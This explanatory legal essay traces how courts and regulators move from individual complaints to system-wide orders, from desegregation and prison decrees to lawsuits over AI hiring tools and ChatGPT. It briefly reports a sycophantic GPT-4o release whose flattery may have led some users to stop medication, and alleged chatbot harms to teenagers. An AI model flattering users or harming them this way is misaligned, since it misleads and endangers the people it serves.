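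Anstreicher, Fletcher and Thompson (2022), in *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation*, repeated the test with census records on several million people from areas with 187 medium-sized and large districts. They confirmed large gains for Black Southerners in education, work and wages, and again found little or no effect on whites. They found almost no gains for Black pupils outside the South, where the orders had changed racial integration and school spending much less. The strongest evidence for these orders therefore comes from the region where the original violation was most blatant, and a judge should be cautious about expecting similar gains elsewhere.

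Johnson's results also bear on Derrick Bell's complaint that lawyers pursued racial balance while parents wanted better schools. The gains were larger where spending per pupil rose more after an order, but not where there was more racial mixing. Southern boards had for decades chosen to spend less on schools that only Black children attended, however, so the results don't show that Black pupils could have had the extra money without the mixing.

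Sean Reardon and colleagues, in *Brown Fades* (2012), studied more than 200 districts that judges released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually after release compared with districts still under an order, and it rose most in the South and in elementary schools. An order can change how a school board assigns pupils without changing where families live or what the board will do after the order ends.

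### What the orders did in prisons

In *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998), Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin argued that judges in the prison cases had in effect made national prison policy, borrowing standards from the federal prison service and professional associations. They argued that this policy largely ended the Southern plantation prison of the kind Judge Henley found in Arkansas. Feeley and Rubin thought that the judges were plainly making policy, though many of the judges' defenders denied it, and that modern courts may do so.

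*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* (Boylan and Mocan, 2020) compares 12 states, including Arkansas and Texas, whose entire prison systems came under federal orders with the other states between 1951 and 2006. Four years before an order, these states spent about 72% as much per prisoner as the others, after adjusting for differences in income. Two years after the order, their spending had caught up.

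With controls for other trends, an order raised running costs per prisoner by about 27%. Deaths in prison fell by 20%, or roughly six a year in an average state. The number of prisoners per resident fell by 12%, and not simply because states moved people to local jails. Spending stayed at the higher level after judges ended the orders.

The states paid for this by cutting cash assistance to poor families by about 22%, without raising more revenue or changing spending on schools and roads. Prisoners could sue over their conditions but welfare recipients could not, so a judge who heard only from the prisoners and the state could not weigh what the families would lose. Lon Fuller's warning about side effects on people outside the courtroom fits this evidence better than it fits most of his own examples. Some judges saw the danger, including the panel that capped California's prison population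 in 2009, which wrote that it would be reluctant to direct more money to prisons at the expense of schools and services for the needy.

These averages also mainly reflect the early orders. After 1980, when the orders became narrower, the effect on running costs shrank to about 16%, and the estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, though too imprecise to rule out a fall. Courts also did not issue the orders at random. Eight of the 12 states were in the South, and Boylan and Mocan have to assume that, without the orders, prisons in the 12 states would have followed the same path as prisons elsewhere.

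### Orders against police departments

The law developed differently in police cases. Los Angeles officers stopped Adolph Lyons, a Black man, for a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued to stop the police from using chokeholds, which had killed at least 15 people in the city. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an injunction, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. He could still claim damages. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the city could keep its policy forever if it was willing to pay for the injuries and deaths.

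Congress partly filled this gap in 1994, after a jury acquitted the officers who had beaten Rodney King. A new law let the US Attorney General sue a police department over a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights, but private citizens cannot bring these cases. The Justice Department usually negotiated a consent decree that included oversight by a monitor.

In *Going Local*, Li Sian Goh (2020) compared police departments under different kinds of federal intervention. She estimated that a consent decree combined with a court-appointed monitor reduced police killings by about 29%, and did not find a similar fall in departments without such a monitor. Killings by any one department are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the school results.

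In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied federal investigations of police departments, the step before a decree. They found that most investigations were followed by somewhat less crime. But in five cities, including Baltimore and Chicago, where the investigation came after a widely publicised incident, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Their leading explanation is that officers abruptly stopped doing much of their work. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in a month. Prison staff can't easily withdraw like this because they still have prisoners to supervise.

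### Three objections to the orders

Critics have long doubted that judges know enough to reorganise an institution. The cuts in cash assistance support that doubt, since a legislature, unlike a judge, has to look at its whole budget. The objection is weaker for the day-to-day running of a prison, because judges usually let officials draft the plan.

Critics also complain that the orders outlive their purpose. The 12 statewide prison orders lasted about 17 years on average, from 11 in South Carolina to 26 in Mississippi. But states prolonged some of the orders themselves, as when Texas spent years denying that its building tenders existed, so length alone can't show that an order has become pointless. Marshall proposed asking whether the order had achieved its purpose. That seems the right test, though the lawyers on each side will usually disagree about the answer.

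Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, law professors who had both worked as public-interest litigators, became sharp critics of how consent decrees affect elections. In *Democracy by Decree*, they argue that a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, officials and court appointees negotiates the decree and then manages it for years, mostly out of public view. An official may welcome this. A commissioner who wants more caseworkers can settle a lawsuit by promising one for every 12 families, then tell the mayor that a court order requires the money. If voters elect the next mayor to spend that money on nurses, the new mayor has to ask a judge for permission.

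Whether this grievance is justified depends on whether the law already required what the commissioner promised. If the law entitles children to safe foster homes, no mayor may stop providing them, whatever the voters want. But the law probably does not require exactly one caseworker for every 12 families, so by promising that ratio the commissioner has turned a policy preference into an obligation for his successors.

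Charles Sabel and William Simon build on that distinction in *Destabilization Rights* (2004). They describe courts moving from long lists of commands to orders that set goals, require the institution to measure and publish its results, and let it choose the means. In the foster-care example, the order would require that fewer children come to harm and let the mayor choose whether to hire caseworkers or nurses. Such an order requires less expertise from the judge, goes out of date less quickly, and lets a new official change the method. Sabel and Simon also think a finding that an institution has broken the law can usefully unsettle it, because managers who had refused to talk to parents or prisoners now have to bargain with them.

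This is the best available answer to Sandler and Schoenbrod, but it relies heavily on honest measurement, which the court in *Coleman* did not get from California's prison officials. A goal-based order also needs a judge who will eventually decide how to meet the goal if the institution fails to meet it.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed the remedies

In Kansas City, a judge could not include the white suburbs in a desegregation plan because they had not deliberately segregated their schools. He instead tried to attract suburban students with new magnet schools. According to Roach, the experiment cost about $500 million and largely failed to integrate the schools or improve results, and many Black residents had never supported it.

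In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge could not order higher pay for school staff to attract suburban pupils. The violation had occurred inside the city, so the remedy had to address its effects there. The ruling has some logic, but it left the judge with a district that had too few white pupils to integrate and no lawful way to bring in more.

In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), an Arizona judge had found that prisoners lacked proper access to the courts and issued a detailed order on prison law libraries, down to their opening hours and the librarians' qualifications. The Supreme Court overturned the order because a poor library does not by itself violate anyone's rights, and the judge had identified only two prisoners whose legal claims had suffered. As with the Philadelphia police in *Rizzo v. Goode*, a few violations could not justify an order over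 the whole institution. The Court also thought the judge should have let the prison authorities propose a solution first.

Requiring proof of widespread harm favours institutions that keep poor records, and a prisoner who can't read may never find out that he had a claim.

The Court made orders easier to end in *Horne v. Flores* (2009), another Arizona case, about teaching English to pupils who did not speak it. A judge had focused on whether the state had provided enough extra money. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the schools now complied with the law by any means, such as better teaching methods, even if funding had not changed. The Court also repeated Sandler and Schoenbrod's concern that officials may bind their successors. Roach criticises the Court for suggesting that judges should end orders over institutions sooner than simpler ones,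 even though reforming an institution takes longer.

### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

Congress went further in 1996 by passing the Prison Litigation Reform Act. *Punishment Poverty and the Limits of Judicial Policymaking* (2023) explains that supporters said the Act would solve two problems: a flood of frivolous lawsuits from prisoners, and court orders that interfered too much in running prisons. Three of the Act's rules matter most for system-level remedies.

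A judge may order a change only after finding that it is "narrowly drawn", goes no further than necessary to correct a violation of a federal right, and is the least intrusive way to do so. For example, if an order requires a prison to let sick prisoners see a doctor within 14 days, the prisoners' lawyers may have to show why a 21-day limit would not be enough. The rule also covers consent decrees, so if a state settles a case by agreeing to more than the law requires, a federal court can no longer enforce the whole agreement. The two sides can still sign a private settlement, but if the state breaks it, the prisoners can't ask the federal court to enforce it as an order.

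Two years after an order, the prison may ask the judge to end it, and it may ask again one year after each refusal. The judge must agree unless a violation is ongoing and the order is still necessary to correct it. If the judge has not decided within 30 days, or 90 if the judge extends the deadline, the order is suspended until the judge decides. The Supreme Court upheld this automatic suspension in 2000.

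The termination rule addresses the complaint that orders never end, but it also means that a successful order loses its justification once the violation is gone. Boylan and Mocan found that states kept spending at the higher level after courts released them from the orders, but they also cite a report that Tennessee's prisons deteriorated once federal supervision ended.

Before suing over prison conditions, a prisoner must use every step of the prison's own complaints procedure, a requirement called exhaustion. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that this includes meeting the prison's deadlines, which may be only a couple of weeks. A prisoner who files late can lose the right to sue even if the complaint is true.

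There are good reasons to give a prison the first chance to fix a problem. A working complaints procedure can get a prisoner his medicine in days, while a lawsuit may take years. But the rule requires prisoners to go through case-by-case review before they can ask for a system-level remedy, and the prison controls that review. In *Perttu v. Richards*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2025, a Michigan prisoner said that the employee he accused of sexual harassment had also destroyed his written complaints. The Court held that a jury should decide such a dispute when the same facts are central to the prisoner's claim.

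The rule works especially badly when harm spreads faster than paperwork can be processed. *Punishment Poverty and the Limits of Judicial Policymaking* describes a prison where more than 40% of the population had tested positive for COVID-19 by November 2020 and 19 elderly prisoners had died. The Supreme Court twice refused to order the prison to change its procedures, relying on the Act both times.

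Margo Schlanger, a law professor who has collected much of the data on these cases, found that by 2001 federal lawsuits by prisoners had fallen 43% from their 1995 peak, while the number of people behind bars had risen 23%. If the Act had mainly removed frivolous cases, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often, but she found that they did not. Her figures also show a long decline in system-wide supervision. Between the early 1980s and the mid-2000s, the share of state prisoners in institutions under a court order fell from 43% to 22%, and the share of people in local jails under such orders fell from 51% to 20%. Some of that decline must have come before the Act, since judges had become less receptive and prisoners' lawyers had lost much of their funding during the 1980s.

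### The Justice Department withdraws in 2025

Police decrees depend on the Justice Department's willingness to sue, which changed in 2025. On May 21 the department moved to drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville. It had investigated both cities' police after officers killed George Floyd and Breonna Taylor in 2020. Both cities had agreed to decrees, but no judge had yet approved them. The department also closed its investigations of six other forces, including those in Phoenix and Memphis, and withdrew its findings against them. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its civil rights division, argued that such decrees took control of the police away from local communities.

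A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case within days, but the city was still bound by a 2023 agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state court can enforce. Louisville had no such agreement. Its mayor announced that the city would carry out its own reforms and hire an outside monitor, but a later mayor could drop that plan without asking a court.

Sandler and Schoenbrod's argument for local democracy gives only limited support to the withdrawal, since the elected leaders of both cities had accepted the decrees and said they would continue with reform. A change of national government ended the cases. People whom the police had mistreated could not take over the cases, and the ruling in Lyons's case was still an obstacle to getting their own injunctions.

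### Roach's two tracks

Roach, a Canadian legal scholar, thinks American courts were wrong to treat individual and systemic remedies as alternatives. If courts offer only individual remedies, a government can pay damages, raise taxes to cover them and carry on as before. If they offer only systemic remedies, they may overlook the people who brought the case. In his view, the California litigation began with prisoners who needed doctors and turned into an argument about overcrowding, while people went on waiting for treatment. Indian courts trying to improve housing ended up authorising slum evictions.

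Roach proposes two tracks at once. On the individual track, the judge acts quickly and firmly, ordering treatment for a sick prisoner or money for a past wrong. On the systemic track, the judge declares what people's rights require, lets the government propose how to meet them, and keeps the case open to check progress. Roach calls this second order a *declaration plus*. If reform fails, the judge learns of it from new individual claims and can then issue more specific orders. Cambridge University Press' *The importance of individual and systemic remedies for violations of human rights* (2021), a short statement of his argument, describes this as a cycle in which systemic reform becomes more intense after each failure.

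Colombia's Constitutional Court issued a similar order in 2004. It combined 108 petitions on behalf of more than 1,000 people displaced by the country's armed conflict. The court gave the government eight to 15 days to address the petitioners' health and housing, and 30 days to address their schooling. For everyone else in the same position, it asked for a plan and a budget. Its later orders became more detailed.

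Simon and two co-authors have argued against the individual track, saying that paying individual claims may use up money the wider reform needs. People who sue may also jump the queue. Roach replies that a government is not a bankrupt company with a fixed sum to share out, and that human rights awards are often modest.

### The First Nations child welfare case

A Canadian case gives reason to doubt that reply. In 2007 the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society, a charity, and the Assembly of First Nations complained to the Canadian Human Rights Commission that Canada underfunded child welfare on reserves. The case went to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which found in January 2016 that Canada had discriminated against First Nations children.

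The fault lay in the funding rules. Canada paid the actual cost of keeping a child in care but gave agencies only limited sums for helping families stay together. An agency might be able to place a struggling mother's children in foster care but unable to afford a support worker for her. Agencies lacked the money to prevent the risk to children, so by the time a child was removed, the risk was real. A tribunal that reviewed each removal separately could therefore have found every one justified.

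The Tribunal also found that Canada had defined *Jordan's Principle* too narrowly. Under this rule, a First Nations child should get a service first, and governments should settle the bill afterwards. It is named after Jordan River Anderson, a five-year-old from Norway House Cree Nation in Manitoba, who died in hospital in 2005 while governments argued over who should pay for his care at home.

The Tribunal then ordered both individual and systemic remedies. For individual children, it set deadlines in 2017 for deciding requests under Jordan's Principle, normally 48 hours, or 12 hours in urgent cases. In 2019 it awarded C$40,000, the most the law allowed, to each child whom the underfunded system had wrongly removed from home, and to many parents and grandparents. On the systemic side, it kept the case open, repeatedly found that Canada had not complied, and in 2018 ordered it to pay the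 actual cost of prevention as well. The Caring Society later filed Roach's chapter on two-track remedies with the Tribunal as a legal authority.

Compensation was slow, but it came faster than reform. In October 2023, the Federal Court approved a settlement of about C$23 billion covering more than 300,000 people. A year later, First Nations chiefs voted down a C$47.8 billion agreement on long-term reform, which many of them thought gave too little protection against future discrimination. The vote shows that the people an order is meant to help may reject what lawyers and ministers have negotiated, and that reform can stall when those people have a real say in it.

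Compensation did not crowd out reform, since Canada offered twice as much for reform as it paid in compensation. The deadlines for individual requests were harder to make work, because requests under Jordan's Principle grew so quickly that by late 2024 about 140,000 were waiting. Many families were asking for things that ordinary services should have provided, so the slow reform of those services was adding to the backlog. A 48-hour deadline does little for a child whose request is still unopened, and the Tribunal had to start issuing orders on how officials should clear the backlog.

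## Legal routes from one AI complaint to an order against the whole system

The First Nations complaint led to a national order because two organisations brought it for all the affected children and one funding formula had caused the harm. A person whom an AI system has treated badly usually starts with less evidence, perhaps a rejection email or a chat transcript. Her case can become a claim about the whole system if she joins a group action, a public official sues, an international court treats her case as one of many, or she complains to a regulator.

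### The common question in a group action

In an American class action, a judge has to certify the class before it can win as a group. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made certification much harder. Three women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees, arguing that Wal-Mart let local managers set pay and promotions as they liked and that the managers favoured men. The company had about 3,400 stores (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, 2011).

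The Supreme Court refused to let the class proceed. Mondaq's *In Wal-Mart the Supreme Court Significantly Tightens the Requirements for Demonstrating Commonality* sets out the test: everyone's claim must depend on a shared contention whose truth or falsity settles a central issue for all of them "in one stroke". Proof that a manager in Ohio underpaid women does not show that a manager in Texas did the same.

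When one algorithm screens every applicant, their claims can share the common question that was missing in *Dukes*, where Wal-Mart's managers made the decisions. Suppose a model scores 100,000 job applicants and passes 30% of those under 40 but 18% of those over 40. Older applicants then pass at 60% of the younger group's rate, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. An expert can run that comparison once, and the result bears on every older applicant's claim. In *Dukes*, the Court repeated an earlier statement that a biased test given to all applicants would meet the common-question requirement.

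The Court also held that a class formed to obtain an injunction cannot be used to collect individual back pay. A class that mainly seeks money must show that its common questions outweigh the individual ones, which is harder. A class can therefore seek a change to the system somewhat more easily than compensation. Class certification has also mattered more since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need.

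### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American test of this theory is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept his claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group.

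In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim go forward as a *collective action*, which people must choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had argued that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that the collective included only people whom the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. She reasoned that whether the AI disadvantaged people over 40 was a question common to all of them, even if some employers relied on it more than others.

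Lin also found that applicants can seek an injunction without showing that they would have got the job. Having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury, provided they intend to apply through Workday again. An applicant's qualifications may still matter to a claim for damages, so she suggested that a trial could decide liability and an injunction first and individual payments later.

Mobley needed only plausible allegations at the stage of the 2025 order, so the court did not find that the software discriminates, or even that it works the same way for everyone. Workday had warned that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, and more than 15,000 joined. Most of the others may not have heard of the case or may not have qualified.

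The harder stage came in late 2026. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which would include people who had not signed up. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each employer configures them itself.
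- No evidence shows that the AI ever scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point weakens the applicants' own stories as evidence, since people also get rejected without any AI. It does not show that the AI treats age groups equally, which would require comparing scores by age. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have the burden of proof. Gaps in the records favour the defendant, as in *Lewis v. Casey*. Graduation years, which Lin suggested using to send out notices, could roughly substitute for ages if enough applications include them.

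Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Workday argues that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, according to HR Dive. Lin allowed the age claim, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal before the case ends. A higher court could therefore reject the claim after years of work on the evidence.

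### When personalised outputs split a group apart

AI can also make people's experiences less alike. A city that replaces its printed guide to eviction with a chatbot no longer gives every tenant the same information. If the chatbot misleads 800 tenants in different conversations, and the law requires each tenant to prove what it told her and that she relied on it, a judge faces 800 small trials. Many language models also vary their answers at random, so even tenants who typed the same question may have read different advice.

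Plaintiffs whose circumstances differ can sometimes still raise common questions by challenging an earlier decision that affected all of them. When OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, users had different conversations with the same model. Whether the company tested that model carelessly would be a common question, but whether the model's flattery led particular users to stop taking their medication would depend on each user's illness, conversation and reasons.

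Legislators can help by prohibiting the use of a tool regardless of its result. Massachusetts bans lie detectors in hiring, and an applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS over an AI video interview that he said worked as a lie detector. On that theory, everyone who took the interview has the same claim, and nobody has to prove that a fairer interview would have led to a job. But a blanket ban also prohibits harmless uses of the tool.

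### Arbitration clauses

Many people lose the chance to join a group action when they accept a company's terms of service. An *arbitration clause* sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often forbids group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced the ban on group claims in their arbitration clause, even though California law treated many such bans as unfair. Few people will hire a lawyer over a claim that small, and even fewer will pay an expert to examine an algorithm.

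An arbitrator who hears one customer's claim usually decides in private and sets no precedent, so other customers gain nothing from a win. Customers can sometimes avoid an arbitration clause. California does not let a contract take away a person's right to seek an injunction that protects the general public. To enforce the clause, a company must also have drawn customers' attention to its terms. In a dispute over Grok subscription renewals, xAI failed to force arbitration because a judge thought the notice on its sign-up page was too easy to miss, as Bot Mutiny reported.

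These exceptions help some plaintiffs, but a public enforcer does not need them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement does not bind a government agency that never signed it.

### Private and state suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits over ChatGPT show how much it matters who sues. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They must link his death to a defect in ChatGPT or to the company's carelessness, and his conversations with ChatGPT are central evidence. They asked for damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, end conversations about methods of suicide and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

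A suit over one death can ask for a system-level remedy, but getting one is much harder. California's unfair competition law lets a private person seek such an injunction only if she has lost money or property, such as a subscription fee. OpenAI could also settle with the family without changing the product, much as the Australian government ended Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt case by cancelling her debt.

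*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco on October 14, 2026. The lawyers expect these to join a proceeding that already coordinates many earlier ones. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to them. A proposed class action, filed the day before, concerns the collection of children's data. That collection is probably better suited to a class because it is far more uniform than millions of conversations.

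A state can use deaths and injuries as evidence without proving that ChatGPT caused each one. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's authority to enforce consumer law in the public interest and expressly disclaims any federal claim. It quotes OpenAI's safety advertising and contrasts it with reports of errors and harm. To prove deception, Florida has to show that the advertising was likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

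Florida cites a study in which about 45% of AI answers to questions about the news contained errors or misrepresentations. The study covered several chatbots, so it does not give ChatGPT's error rate. It may still help the state, which claims that OpenAI oversold the product's reliability, but it would do very little to help a family prove why one person died.

The remedies sought vary just as much. Florida brings ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also seeks orders that would stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the eight states that sued in October want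 fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued in November over deceptive safety claims and the development of models that could endanger the public.

| | Main wrong alleged | What the plaintiff has to prove | Order |
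|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits over deaths and injuries | A defective product or carelessness | That the fault helped cause this person's harm | Damages, and in the Raines' case new safeguards and audits |
| Florida, June 2026 | Deception, negligence, a defective product and public nuisance | Misleading claims, or an unreasonable interference with public safety | Penalties, truthful marketing, limits on minors' data and an end to the nuisance |
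| Eight states, October 2026 | Unfounded safety claims and misuse of children's data | A breach of each state's own law | Fines, safeguards, data deletion and limits on testing |
| California, November 2026 | Deceptive safety claims and dangerous models | Misleading claims, or a substantial and unreasonable public harm | For a public nuisance, courts can order the defendant to remove the cause |

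A deception claim is easier to prove but may lead to a weaker remedy. If a judge finds only that OpenAI misled parents, the company could obey the order by adding warnings and dropping the word "safe", without changing the model. A public nuisance ruling goes further because it requires the defendant to remove the cause of the harm. But courts disagree about whether that doctrine covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

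State officials can also demand a company's records before they sue. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about advertising, user retention, minors and the policies governing its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. By contrast, the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case waited more than two years for a court to order the release of comparable records.

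Counting Florida, at least nine state courts will consider similar claims, and their orders may conflict. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Its call for industry-wide policies has merit, because a court order against OpenAI would not protect a teenager who switches to another chatbot.

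### What the federal retreat from disparate impact removes

Public enforcement depends on officials' willingness to enforce the law. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency most relevant to hiring, had supported Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss his case. It had relied on guidance about AI in hiring that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

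Without disparate-impact liability, most biased software would escape the law. A model trained on past hiring decisions can disadvantage older applicants without anyone intending it, and in *Mobley* the claims of intentional discrimination have already failed. Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability pressures employers to balance their results by race even when nobody has discriminated. That is a real risk if a regulator treats every statistical gap as proof, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it.

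Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and applicants and states can still sue under it. But they have lost the EEOC as an investigator, which can demand records, open a case without a complainant and ignore arbitration clauses. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the EEOC also doesn't have to meet the requirements for a class action, so it could have avoided the dispute over common questions that has occupied Mobley's lawyers for years. Private plaintiffs now have to pay for the statistical work themselves, often before they know whether a disparity exists.

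### One case for thousands at the European Court of Human Rights

When the European Court of Human Rights receives too many similar cases, it can issue a *pilot judgment*. It picks one case, identifies the fault in the country's law or practice that produced it, and tells the government to provide a general remedy. It can put the similar cases on hold in the meantime.

The European Court of Human Rights issued its first pilot judgment in *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004). Poland's borders moved west after the Second World War, and people who had lost land beyond the Bug River were entitled to compensation. The state had too little land to give them and kept restricting their right to it. Jerzy Broniowski's family had received about 2% of what it was owed. The court had 167 similar applications waiting and counted almost 80,000 people with the same claim. It told Poland to make the right effective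 for all of them or give them something equivalent, but left the method to the government.

In 2005 Poland passed a law that paid claimants 20% of the value of their lost property, and the court in Strasbourg later accepted the law. Although a claimant who had hoped for full payment might reasonably feel cheated, the law also covered tens of thousands of people who had never gone to the court, and hearing their cases one by one would have taken decades.

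The court used the same procedure for Italy's crowded prisons in *Torreggiani v. Italy* (2013). Seven prisoners had about three square metres each. The court gave Italy a year to create effective remedies and postponed similar cases. Italy used alternatives to prison more often and offered prisoners shorter sentences or money for time spent in bad conditions. Its prison population fell from about 66,000 to below 55,000, but had risen above 60,000 again by 2024.

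The procedure works only if the government responds. Ukraine failed to carry out a 2009 pilot judgment about court awards it had not paid. In 2017 the court removed more than 12,000 pending applications from its list and left them to the political body that supervises compliance with its judgments. The applicants received neither the general remedy they had waited for nor individual rulings.

A national benefits algorithm would suit a pilot judgment well, since one faulty rule could affect thousands of people in the same way. The person bringing the case would first have to go through the national courts and show that the algorithm violated a human right. The European Court of Human Rights has less power over a private company's chatbot, because it hears complaints only against states. It could criticise a government for failing to regulate the chatbot but could not order the company to change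 it.

### What a complaint under the EU AI Act can trigger

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a union or a worried engineer can also complain. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not guarantee an investigation or a decision. EU privacy law gives complainants more power, because they can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint for three months.

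Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers significant decisions based on most of the "high-risk" systems the Act lists, including those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Suppose an applicant in Lyon learns from such an explanation that software marked her down for a two-year gap in her work history. She can't tell from one explanation whether the rule excludes many mothers. A union that collects 50 explanations may see the pattern and send them to the regulator with a complaint. The regulator can then demand the provider's documentation and training data, and under strict conditions its source code. Only the regulator can order changes to the software, which it can do under Article 79 if it finds a breach.

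A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed much of this. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and benefits now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Until the duties apply, a regulator can hardly find that a hiring tool has breached them, and employers don't have to keep the logs that would support a good explanation. Complaints about practices the Act bans, such as most uses of AI to read workers' emotions, can already lead to action.

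### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the routes from 1 (best) to 4. For evidence, 1 means the person with the complaint has the least to prove.

| Route | Speed | Evidence needed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market regulator | 1. It can require correction within 15 working days of finding a breach, but most high-risk duties have not started. | 1. A complaint needs only reasonable grounds, and the regulator can get the data. | 2. The system, wherever in the EU the provider sells it. |
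| State attorney general | 2. The states' 2023 cases against Meta took almost three years to settle. | 2. The state can demand records and need not prove each injury. | 4. Formally one state, though a company may change its product everywhere. |
| Group action | 3. *Mobley* will have taken four years to reach a hearing on certification. | 4. The plaintiffs need common proof before trial and usually pay for it. | 3. Everyone in the class, which may include people who applied to hundreds of employers. |
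| Pilot judgment | 4. *Broniowski* took eight years, and national courts come first. | 3. One proven violation, plus signs that many others share it. | 1. Everyone in the country whom the faulty law or practice affects. |

The EU regulator's advantage is mostly theoretical, since nobody has yet seen how these authorities treat complaints about high-risk systems. For an American harmed by a chatbot, a state attorney general is the better option today, though the complainant cannot force the attorney general to act. Group actions rank low on speed and evidence, but they don't depend on an official's priorities, which matters more since the EEOC's withdrawal.

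A private lawsuit and a state case can also proceed at the same time. The Raines can pursue damages for their son's death while California seeks changes that would protect other users, and evidence made public in either case can help the other.

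## What a system-level remedy changes in an AI deployment

An attorney general who wins a case against an AI company, or a regulator who finds a breach, still has to choose whether to change the model or another part of the system. For example, the hiring software in Lyon marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in her work history. Its supplier could retrain it, or the employer could lower the required score, have a recruiter read the rejected applications, or stop using the software. Outsiders can check some of these changes much more easily than others.

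### Seven places to change a system

| Part of the system | What an overseer can order | How it can check | How the change can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove unlawful data or add missing cases | Inspect the data and the records of their origin | The model learns a substitute for what the developer removed |
| Model weights | Retrain or delete the model | Test the new model on unseen cases | Retraining damages answers that used to be right, or old copies survive |
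| Instructions and filters | Add a rule or block certain outputs | Send test requests in many wordings and languages | Users get around the rule, often by accident |
| Decision thresholds | Change the score at which the system refuses or flags someone | Recalculate decisions from logged scores | One kind of error replaces another |
| Product defaults | Switch a feature off unless the user chooses it | Open new accounts and look | The design pushes users to switch it back on |
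| Human procedures | Make trained staff check outputs before acting | Plant files with known errors and count how many staff catch | Staff approve whatever the software suggests |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the system | Inspect sites, contracts and software | The deployer buys a similar tool or returns to a worse process |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Deleting the training data afterwards does not change them, so an order to delete data usually has to come with an order to retrain or delete the model. Retraining can also fail to fix the problem. If the supplier removes work gaps from the data, the model may start giving lower scores to people whose latest reference is three years old, which excludes many of the same mothers. An overseer should compare rejection rates before and after the change, because the removal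 of a data field is weak evidence that the outcomes have changed.

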